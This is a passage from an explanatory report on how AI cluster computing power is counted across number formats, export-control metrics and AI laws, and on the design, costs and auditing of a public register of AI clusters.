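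A list of AI clusters could instead publish one dense peak per format. For 100,000 B300s, the entry would show 0.125 exaflop/s in FP64, 225 in 16-bit arithmetic, 450 in FP8 and 1,350 in FP4. For the same number of Rubin chips, it would show 3.3, 400, 1,750 and 3,500. Readers could see that Rubin's advantage is much smaller in 16-bit than in 8-bit arithmetic, and scientists could see that both clusters are weak in FP64 for their size. The compilers would add a column when a new format came into use and keep the old columns so that every series could continue. They would leave a blank where a chip had no hardware for a format.

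The compilers would still have to choose one column to rank by. FP8 looks like the best choice in 2026, since all the recent chips compared above support it and developers use it for training. When developers moved to another format, the compilers could publish rankings by both the old and the new one for a few years. They would also need to define each format precisely, especially the 4-bit ones.

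Peak speeds don't account for the network, the software or the power supply, so the list should also have a column for measured training speed. A half-hour test on all of Colossus as it stood in early 2025 would have used about $100,000 of machine time, by the same calculation as before, plus the engineers' preparation. Some owners would refuse to run the test, as they refuse to run HPL. Their entries would still show peak speeds, but the training-speed column would be blank to show that nobody had measured how well the chips work together.

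## How do laws count computing power, and at what precision?

Regulators faced the question of how to count operations of different precision long before AI clusters existed, and they have handled it in several ways. One export-control metric counts only 64-bit operations, as the TOP500 does. Another multiplies speed by the number of bits in each operation. The European Union counts every training operation equally, whatever its precision, and several American texts set a threshold without naming a number format.

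| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Treatment of precision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Theoretical Performance | Speed of a computer | 260 million operations per second until 1998, then higher | Shorter numbers count for less | Replaced in 2006 |
| Adjusted Peak Performance | Speed of a computer | 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second in 2006, since raised | 64-bit only | In force |
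| Total Processing Performance | Speed of a chip | 4,800 | Speed × bits | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Not stated | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department's proposed rule | Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Not stated | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act | Total for training a model | 10^25 operations | All operations equal | In force |
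| California's SB 53 | Total for training a model | 10^26 operations | Not stated | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Total for training a model | 10^26 operations | Not stated | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Composite Theoretical Performance

Governments restrict exports of fast computers because a buyer could use them to design weapons. Many coordinate these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members (40 states in 2006) agree on lists of goods with both civilian and military uses. For more than a decade, officials measured computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). They multiplied a processor's peak speed by a factor for the length of its numbers:

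factor = 1/3 + number of bits ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation therefore counted as 1, a 32-bit operation as two thirds, a 16-bit operation as a half and an 8-bit operation as five twelfths.

CTP also gave less credit for extra processors that didn't share memory. The second to the 32nd counted for at most 75% of their speed, and those beyond the 256th for at most 30%. Processors that exchanged less than 20 megabytes per second with the rest counted for even less. These discounts were an early attempt to account for the network, as any ranking of AI clusters must. But the 20-megabyte threshold was fixed, and the links in a training cluster are now more than a thousand times as fast.

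The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, said in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that CTP no longer distinguished specialised supercomputers from clusters of cheap processors. It explained that cheap processors had gained instructions for handling sound and video in short numbers. Counting those instructions could make a machine look twice as capable of scientific work as it was.

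The officials had considered other replacements, such as counting processors or adding memory or network bandwidth to the formula. They found that these were hard to define precisely or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The Bureau decided that 64-bit speed was the most meaningful measure for export control. The Wassenaar states agreed on a new formula in December 2005, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the United States adopted it in April 2006:

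APP = weight × peak 64-bit speed, added up over all processors

The unit is the weighted teraflop/s, or WT. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, which roughly reflects how the two types compared on real applications. A processor with no 64-bit floating-point arithmetic counts as zero. Exporters don't add up the performance of processors connected only by an ordinary local network.

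Officials used the TOP500 when they set the limit for computers at 0.75 WT. They chose that figure partly because the list showed that China already had clusters that powerful, built from ordinary parts. For processors with a weight of 0.3, the limit equals a peak of 2.5 teraflop/s. The TOP500 would be a weaker guide today because several of China's fastest machines are missing from it.

For AI chips, APP has the same fault as the TOP500's rule. The Bureau's text doesn't make clear which weight a GPU should get, so we assume 0.3:

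NVIDIA H100: 0.3 × 67 teraflop/s = 20 WT

NVIDIA B300: 0.3 × 1.25 teraflop/s = 0.375 WT

The B300 is a much stronger AI chip than the H100 but has less than 2% of its APP. A single B300 would have fallen below the 2006 limit. With a weight of 0.9, both chips' APP would triple and the ratio would stay the same. Google's TPUs would score zero, and only the ordinary processors in their servers would count.

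A separate limit applies to the technology for developing or producing fast computers. It was 24 WT in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), up 600-fold from 0.04 WT in 2006. Regulators had doubled it about every two years to keep up with ordinary hardware. If we count only the GPUs, a computer needs two H100s or 65 B300s to exceed 24 WT.

### Total Processing Performance

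The Bureau uses a different measure for AI chips. It first controlled them by speed and bit length in October 2022, together with a test of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. In 2023 it dropped the data-exchange test and defined Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits

The number of bits is the length of the longest input to the multiplication. The speed is the highest the manufacturer claims, excluding any gain from sparsity. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on datasheets. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

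The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, 300 trillion at 16 bits or 75 trillion at 64 bits, so the measure also covers fast scientific chips. The Bureau added a second test for smaller chips because a buyer could otherwise combine them in large numbers. This test covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they also have at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of silicon.

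The table applies both measures to three NVIDIA chips, using the dense peaks given earlier.

| Chip | APP (WT) | 64-bit speed × 64 | 16-bit speed × 16 | FP8 speed × 8 | FP4 speed × 4 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 20 | 4,300 | 15,800 | 15,800 | none | 15,800 |
| B300 | 0.375 | 80 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 9.9 | 2,100 | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

From the H100 to the B300, APP falls by 98% while TPP rises 3.4-fold.

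The choice between TPP and APP affects which chips a rule can exclude. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its policy on exports to China and Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as the H200. If an exporter meets certain conditions, officials now review the licence application case by case instead of presuming refusal. The B300 is far above that limit. If the Bureau had used APP, any limit low enough to exclude the B300 would also have excluded the H200, because the H200's 64-bit speed is more than 50 times the B300's.

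The chips must also have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so the Bureau no longer relies on arithmetic speed alone for these decisions.

The three measures weight number formats differently. The next table shows how much one operation in each format counts compared with a 64-bit operation, leaving out APP's weights for processor type.

| Number of bits | CTP | APP | TPP |
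|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

CTP's rates would have suited AI chips better than its replacement's. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would count as about 825 trillion under CTP, while its 64-bit speed is 67 trillion. In 2006, regulators stopped counting operations on short numbers because those operations had little to do with weapons simulations. That was reasonable at the time, but they later became the main work of the most sensitive chips.

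TPP's conversion rates between number formats work well as long as halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. This holds from 16-bit to 8-bit on the H100 and B300, so each chip gets the same TPP in either format. Rubin's 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed, so its TPP depends on the format. For licensing, the highest value counts.

Regulators have kept both measures. The Export Administration Regulations, as they stood in August 2026, still require licence applicants to state the APP of a computer, and also require the total TPP of AI chips. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) puts the Wassenaar controls into EU law, so European exporters have to calculate APP too.

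### The threshold for clusters

Export controls apply to goods that cross a border, so their measures apply to a single chip or computer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), covered whole clusters inside the United States. It required the Commerce Department to make owners report the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters.

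Biden's AI executive order required companies to report a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data centre and connected at over 100 gigabits per second, and if the cluster had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order didn't make clear which precision companies should use.

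The choice makes a large difference. This table shows how many chips it takes to reach 10^20 operations per second.

| Format | H100 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.5 million | 80 million | 3 million |
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 44,000 | 25,000 |
| FP8 | 51,000 | 22,000 | 5,700 |
| FP4 | none | 7,400 | 2,900 |

In FP64, no machine on the TOP500 comes near the threshold of 10^20 flop/s. El Capitan has the highest Rpeak, 2.821 exaflop/s, which is less than 3% of the threshold. The combined Rmax of all 500 machines in November 2026 is a fifth of it. In FP8, El Capitan's peak of about 87 exaflop/s would fall just short.

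The words "for training AI" rule out the FP64 reading, since nobody trains large models in that format. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format suitable for training. But an owner with 60,000 H100s could have argued for 16-bit arithmetic and reported nothing, while one who used FP8 would have had to report the same cluster, because the H100's peak speed in FP8 is twice its peak in 16-bit. Rubin's peak in FP4 is almost nine times its peak in 16-bit.

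In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have kept the threshold of 10^20 but excluded speeds with sparsity (Federal Register, 2024). It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Each of these points could otherwise have changed a cluster's speed by a factor of two. But the proposal still referred only to "integer or floating-point operations", without specifying their precision.

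The proposal also raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre. Companies would have notified the Bureau every quarter if they had such a cluster or planned to acquire one within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. The Bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for clusters or models and promised to keep their answers confidential.

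President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the Department had issued a final rule.

A definition in the United States Code also omits precision. It describes exascale computing as computing on a machine that performs near or above 10^18 operations per second. Congress presumably meant 64-bit arithmetic, since the passage concerns the Department of Energy's scientific computers, but taken literally, the definition would include 29 Rubin chips running in FP4.

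### Thresholds for training

The AI laws now in force count the operations used to train a model. Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities. The model can then be classed as having "systemic risk", which gives its developer additional duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

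The Act does not specify a precision, but in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines under which developers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision" (European Commission, 2025). Neither of the two state laws specifies a precision, though the natural reading of "integer or floating-point operations" is also that each operation counts once.

Equal counting works much better for totals than for comparing the speed of clusters, where a change of format would make the same hardware look faster. The guidelines' estimate of the total for a language model uses the six operations per parameter and token described earlier, whatever the number of bits. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in either BF16 or FP8, though the FP8 run finishes sooner. If the law weighted operations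 by their bits, as TPP does, and took 16-bit operations as the standard, the developer could switch to FP8 and report 0.6 × 10^25. That would put the model below the EU threshold, even though its size and training data were the same.

A 4-bit operation may contribute slightly less to a model than a 16-bit one, but an error of a few per cent from counting them equally hardly matters when the thresholds are powers of ten.

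Deciding which operations to count is harder. For the EU threshold, the Commission includes the operations used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count. Developers may leave out tests of the finished model, failed experiments and calculations repeated to save memory. They may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, so the smaller model could stay below the threshold even if its parent is far above it.

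The compute count also affects companies that modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company normally takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

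Developers' duties under these parts of the Act began in August 2025. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### From speed to total

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by their running time in seconds, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation.

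Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and reaches 35% of their BF16 peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. The total is

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

This is 27 times the EU threshold and 2.7 times the one in California and New York. The run passes 10^25 operations after a little over three days and 10^26 after about 33 days.

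The chips' peak speed is twice as high in FP8. If the company still reached 35% of that peak, it could perform 5.4 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days, enough for a larger model or more training data. But utilisation often falls when the peak rises. At 20% of the FP8 peak, the total would be 3.1 × 10^26, only slightly more than in BF16.

If a law counted only FP64 operations, the total would be near zero in both cases, because the run would do almost none. The company could then train the world's largest model without coming close to any threshold.

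The peak and the utilisation must refer to the same format. If the company took the FP8 peak but kept a utilisation figure from BF16 runs, it could double its estimate by mistake.

Utilisation is the least reliable part of such an estimate. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with one billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Using a peak of 989 teraflop/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations. But at six operations per parameter for each token, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach this total, three times as many as any other language model in the Commission's examples. The true utilisation was probably far below 50%, or the hours included work other than training this model.

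The Commission asks developers for estimates that, in their best judgement, are within 30% of the true figure, and developers must document their assumptions. A developer that has measured its own utilisation can meet this standard, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates of the run probably can't.

### What a cluster's speed doesn't reveal

An outsider who knows only the cluster's speed can say even less. In 90 days, the 100,000 H100s in the example could train

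- one model with 2.7 × 10^26 operations, above all three thresholds
- ten models with 2.7 × 10^25 each, above the EU threshold but below the other two
- thirty models with 9 × 10^24 each, below all three.

They could also spend the whole time answering users' questions and train nothing. The cluster's peak speed would be the same in every case, and its electricity consumption might be too.

A slower cluster can perform as many operations if it runs for longer. At the same utilisation, 20,000 H100s would take about 167 days to perform 10^26 operations, although their combined BF16 peak is about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, only a fifth of the executive order's threshold for clusters. A developer could also train a model on one cluster and refine it on another, and neither cluster's speed would then account for the total number of operations. The order and the proposed rule therefore had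 separate thresholds for clusters and for training runs.

Speed does set an upper limit on the number of operations. Even at 100% utilisation, 100,000 H100s can't perform more than about 7.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days in BF16, or 1.5 × 10^27 in FP8. A regulator who knew the cluster's speed in each format could reject a reported total above the limit. Underreporting would be much harder to detect, because the regulator would also need to know how long the chips had run and what they had been doing.

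## Would a public, audited register of AI clusters work?

A register could work in countries that made reporting compulsory, as long as it counted chips instead of benchmarking them and published only some of the data it collected. It would be much weaker at showing what the chips were used for, and it would need outside estimates for countries that didn't take part. The table sets out one possible design.

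| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports | The company that operates the chips |
| Minimum size | 2 × 10^19 FP8 operations per second, added up over all the company's sites |
| What counts as one cluster | The chips on one campus |
| Basis of the figure | An inventory, with a timed run when a cluster is new |
| Formats | Dense peak in FP64, 16-bit, FP8 and FP4 |
| Frequency | Every three months |
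| Auditor | Chosen by the regulator |
| Published | Operator, country, rounded speeds and how the auditor checked them |

### Who reports

The minimum size equals about 10,000 H100s, 4,400 B300s or 1,100 Rubin chips. Chips without FP8 units would count at their 16-bit speed, so an operator would need about 64,000 of NVIDIA's older A100s to reach the minimum.

A cluster of this size could train a model large enough to fall under existing laws. At 40% of its FP8 peak, it would perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about two weeks, and 10^26, the threshold in California and New York, in 145 days. President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold for clusters five times as high, at 10^20 operations per second, which now looks too high. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of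 that year's Claude models, including some of its most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A cluster well below the order's threshold could have trained any of those models in less than five months.

The rule would count all of a company's chips together, because a company could avoid a per-site minimum by putting 9,000 H100s at each of three sites. Once the total passed the minimum, the company would have to list every site with the equivalent of at least 1,000 H100s, the smallest size Epoch AI's dataset now includes.

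Cloud companies complicate the count because one company operates the chips and another uses them. Suppose a cloud company has 50,000 chips and rents 30,000 of them to an AI developer for a year. If both listed the chips they controlled, the register would show 80,000. Only the cloud company should therefore list the chips publicly, and it should name its largest customers to the regulator. The developer should also tell the regulator about its long rental contracts. Otherwise it could rent 8,000 chips from each of three cloud companies and control 24,000 without anyone noticing.

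The regulator would also have to decide whether to raise the minimum as clusters grow. For 2017 to 2024, Epoch AI used a moving minimum of 1% of the largest cluster known at the time, which keeps a dataset manageable. In a law, a moving minimum would make a company's duties depend on how much its rivals had built. It would also release clusters from reporting just as better training methods made them more useful. A fixed minimum avoids both problems but covers more companies every year, so the law should require a review of the minimum at set intervals.

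### Several sites and upgrades

Treating each campus as one cluster makes inspection easier, because an inspector can walk around a campus. But companies may train one model across several campuses. If a company used 60,000 chips in Ohio and 40,000 in Texas for the same run, the register could keep two entries and add a note linking them. The regulator would also need to know the speed of the connection between the sites, because a single entry of 100,000 chips would overstate what they could do together if that connection were slow.

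Clusters also change after they open. Epoch AI creates a new record when an upgrade adds more than 20% to a cluster's performance or replaces most of its chips, and links the new record to the old one. A register could copy this rule, which would let readers follow a site over time without counting it twice. Epoch AI also includes and labels planned clusters. A register should leave these out of its totals, since companies often announce more than they build.

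The speed of the largest known AI site has recently doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a published figure for its speed would be too low by a factor of 1.35 after three months, 1.8 after six months and 3.3 after a year. Two editions a year are enough for the TOP500, but a register of AI clusters would need quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department also proposed in 2024. The TOP500 invites anyone to report entries that are no longer valid, whereas operators on a compulsory register would have to report closures and sales themselves.

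### What a timed run would cost

A timed run, unlike an inventory, can measure how well the chips work together. To estimate its cost, we assume that the test occupies 100,000 chips for six hours, including the warm-up and one or two failed attempts. We also assume that the operator loses another two hours saving the interrupted work, restarting it and returning to full speed. Rental prices vary with the chip, the contract and the month, so the table gives three prices per chip-hour.

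| Rental price per chip-hour | Six-hour test | Interrupted work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.2 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| $3 | $1.8 million | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| $5 | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |

The six-hour test would cost companies that own their chips less than the rental price. By the calculation used earlier for Colossus, the hardware costs about $1 per chip-hour, so the test would cost about $600,000, plus the engineers' time.

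These are small sums for such a cluster. At $3 an hour per chip, 100,000 chips would rent for $2.6 billion a year, and two tests a year would cost about 0.2% of that. Cost probably wouldn't be the reason if a company refused the test.

Hardware faults are a bigger practical problem. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 12 during a six-hour test. The test would therefore have to allow restarts, which would make it more realistic than a short benchmark but harder to run the same way everywhere.

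Operators could avoid most of the interruption by running the test before a new cluster starts work, when their engineers have to test the machine anyway. They would repeat it only after a large upgrade. The result should not decide who has to report, because an operator could get a low score by running the test badly.

### Checking an inventory

An inventory is cheaper than a timed run. If six inspectors spent ten working days at a site and each cost $2,000 a day, the visit would cost $120,000, or 5% of the middle estimate for a timed run. The chips could also keep working during the visit.

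The inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a share f of the entries in an inventory is false, and the inspectors check n entries at random, then

chance of missing every false entry = (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the entries are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are false, 299 checks are needed for the same chance. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the cluster, as with the sampling of nodes for the Green500.

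Inspectors can catch an operator who claims chips it doesn't have by picking serial numbers from the inventory and asking to see those chips. To catch an operator who has more chips than it admits, they have to pick locations instead. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 72 in each rack fills about 1,400 racks, and inspectors could choose some of these from the floor plan and compare their contents with the inventory. This wouldn't find extra chips in a building the operator hadn't disclosed.

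Electricity use can expose a building that holds more chips than its operator declared. Under the formula Epoch AI uses for its dataset, 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts at full load, including cooling. If the operator declared only 60,000, the formula would give 87 megawatts, and a reading of 145 from the grid company would need an explanation. A low reading is much weaker evidence, because the chips may be idle. The formula also depends on the type of chip, so power records can't replace inspecting the racks.

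An auditor could also check the number of chips a company declares against its accounts. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's hardware cost by multiplying the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the servers, by 1.23 for the equipment that connects them, and by 0.85 for the discount that large buyers usually get. Together, the three factors come to about 1.71. If chips cost $20,000 each, 100,000 of them should appear in the accounts as roughly $3.4 billion of hardware. An auditor who found invoices for twice that amount would have reason to look for more chips or another explanation for the spending.

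Auditors can compare the chip maker's sales records with the buyer's inventory, but sales records don't show where chips went after delivery. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about this in December 2026. Huang said he had been unaware that a customer, Megaspeed, was diverting NVIDIA chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips NVIDIA shipped to Megaspeed. A regulator should not depend on a seller to establish where its chips are, especially if the seller could lose a customer as a result.

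None of these checks is sufficient alone, but an operator would have to falsify several independent records to defeat them all. To hide 40,000 H100s, for example, it would have to deceive the inspectors, the company's accountants, the grid company and NVIDIA.

### Who audits

Database vendors choose and pay the auditors who certify their TPC results. For a register with legal consequences, the regulator should choose the auditor and recover the cost through a fee on all operators, so that an auditor who finds a problem doesn't lose a client.

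Some AI companies already let outsiders see far more than a chip count. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

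A register's auditor could work in a similar way, examining the serial numbers, invoices and power records but publishing only a conclusion and a list of the checks. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but they would know what had been checked. The evidence would also be easier to judge than METR's. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but a count of chips in a rack rarely has more than one.

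Auditors with such access may soon be common. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. Their job is to judge safety, so a register would probably need other auditors who know data centres and accounting.

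### What to publish

Operators can reasonably object to publication because exact figures could help competitors and detailed entries could help attackers choose targets. Splitting each entry can largely address both objections.

| Public | Regulator and auditor only |
|---|---|
| Name of the operator | Names of large customers |
| Country, or state in a large country | Address and floor plan |
| Dense peak in each format, to two significant digits | Number of chips of each type, with serial numbers |
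| Quarter to which the figures apply | Dates of deliveries and planned upgrades |
| Result of the timed run, if there was one | Network design and power records |
| Checks the auditor made, with dates | Share of capacity used for training |

Rounding to two significant digits changes a figure by at most about 5%. Epoch AI rounds its Chinese entries to one digit, which can change a figure by a third and is too coarse for tracking quarterly growth. The regulator could also publish each quarter's figures three months late. At the recent pace of growth, the largest site would by then be about 35% faster than its entry. The delay would make the figure less useful to a rival but would hardly matter to someone studying the trend.

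Companies do disclose sensitive figures when they see a reason to. OpenAI's chief scientist published a measure of the progress of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and admitted that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic has published figures on how it divides its computing power, as part of a set of metrics that Wheatley covered in September in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). But both companies chose what to release and when. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers, and a company could say the same about almost any detail of a cluster. The law would therefore have to specify which fields are public rather than let each operator decide.

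The European Union has already had to make such choices for its register of data centres, although the register measures energy and not computing power. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and a delegated regulation of 2024, operators must report every year on any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. They report its energy and water use, waste heat and renewable energy, among other things, but not how many AI chips it has. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Since 500 kilowatts is enough for only about 390 H100s and their servers, the operator of any other EU site with 1,000 H100s would already have to report.

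The first reports were due in September 2024 and the next in May 2025. Only a minority of the data centres covered by the rule reported in the first round, and response rates varied widely between countries. The Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU, including average efficiency, but keeps each data centre's figures, such as its power use, confidential.

The poor response suggests that a legal duty isn't enough if nobody checks who has failed to report. A register of AI clusters would be easier to enforce, because it would cover far fewer and much larger sites. The servers for 10,000 H100s draw almost 13 megawatts, so a regulator could look for unreported clusters in the grid companies' lists of large customers. The EU's way of protecting confidential figures would work less well, though, because if a country had only two operators of large clusters, each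 could subtract its own clusters' speed from the national total to learn the other's.

Publication could also encourage companies and countries to build more computing power so that they rank higher. The TOP500's founders wanted that kind of competition, but a regulator probably wouldn't. Listing operators alphabetically would do little to prevent it, because newspapers would still sort the table by speed. AI companies already compete for computing power because it helps them train better models and serve more customers, so a place on a list would give them little extra reason to build. Governments are more likely to care about prestige. China's return to the TOP500 suggests that a high rank can matter to a country even when the machine has limited use for AI.

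A company or government that wanted prestige might also exaggerate. An inventory makes this difficult, because the inspectors can ask to see the chips. They should count only chips that have power and a working network connection. Otherwise an operator could report chips still in their boxes as a cluster.

### Idle chips and hidden training

Operators who wanted to avoid regulation would have the opposite incentive and might leave chips unplugged on the day of the count. The inventory should therefore list stored chips separately, and they should count toward the size at which a company must report. The penalty also has to exceed what a company could gain by hiding a cluster, and a $1 million fine would be less than the cost of one timed run.

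Verifying what the chips do is much harder than counting them. Training and answering users' questions can draw similar amounts of power, and an operator could report one as the other. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that every fingerprint logged by a random sample of chips belonged to a declared run.

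The sampling formula applies here too. If a company used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a secret training run, inspectors who examined the logs of 299 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Larger runs would be easier to catch. The scheme requires chips whose logs the owner can't alter. It would also depend on a reliable inventory, because inspectors have to find the chips before they can examine the logs.

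By 2025 researchers had extended this idea to other facts about a cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses chips that could report the amount of compute used in training, the configuration of the cluster, or its location. Location is probably the easiest of these. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip sold to a company in Texas is not in Asia, but it can't identify the building. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software for monitoring the location of its chips, though an owner who wanted to hide a chip's location could decline to install it.

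In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues found that governments could eventually verify agreements in six largely independent ways. These rely on security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Having several approaches matters because a government might not trust a chip designed in a rival country, but could still trust a device its own engineers had examined. They also warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating.

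The verification that AI companies accepted in 2026 relied mainly on people. METR read documents at Anthropic and questioned its researchers' interpretations, which required no new chips. A register could start the same way and add hardware checks later. Until then, the reported share of capacity used for training would be an operator's claim that an auditor had found plausible, and the regulator should label it as such.

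### Countries that stay out

A national law can't compel a foreign government, or a company with no business in the country, to register its clusters. China's fastest machines disappeared from the TOP500 when their owners had reasons to hide them, and a register with inspectors would give those owners more reasons to hide them.

Even so, one country could cover a large part of the world's AI computing capacity. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier. An American law that applied to all their sites, including those abroad, would cover far more than the 10–20% that researchers found from public sources. If a host country objected to American inspectors, its own regulator would have to inspect the sites or accept an auditor from both sides.

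The register could publish outside estimates for the remaining clusters in a separate column. It could also label every figure as audited, declared or estimated, so that readers don't mistake an estimate from a satellite image for an audited total. Epoch AI similarly records the certainty of each entry and explains its reasoning in notes.

Estimates would still favour countries that hide their clusters well. Comparing audited American capacity with estimated Chinese capacity would therefore be much less reliable than either country's ranking of its own sites. It would also be politically risky, because someone who wanted to exaggerate a rival's lead could choose the higher estimate.

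### The American bills of late 2026

In December 2026, Congress had three proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none appears to require companies to report their clusters. Hashim and colleagues compare the three and don't mention such a requirement. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to have advanced models evaluated and to block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards (documents describing a model), risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The requirements would vary with the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards.

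Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The licence wouldn't show how many chips a company has, although the regulator could learn something about them from the application.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to needing a register. In the draft that Hashim and colleagues describe, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could hold companies to limits on the growth of capabilities or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input, and officials would have to measure it to enforce a limit on it. In their announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency but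 don't mention computing power.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the largest site kept doubling in speed every seven months, it would be about six times as fast by then. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state such as California could create a register without waiting for Congress.

### Perplexity instead of computing power

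Even a complete register would measure only the computing power available to build AI models. Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, and Epoch AI combines data on software and compute to estimate how much each contributes to progress. If training became twice as efficient every year, after three years a cluster could train a model that would once have needed eight times as many operations, but its entry in the register would be the same.

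This weakness has led some researchers to look for a measure of the models themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity. Developers begin training a language model by having it predict text, a stage called pretraining, and perplexity measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose the model gives the next three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. For n tokens, the formula is

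perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

The logarithm of the perplexity is the pretraining loss. Both fall as the model improves.

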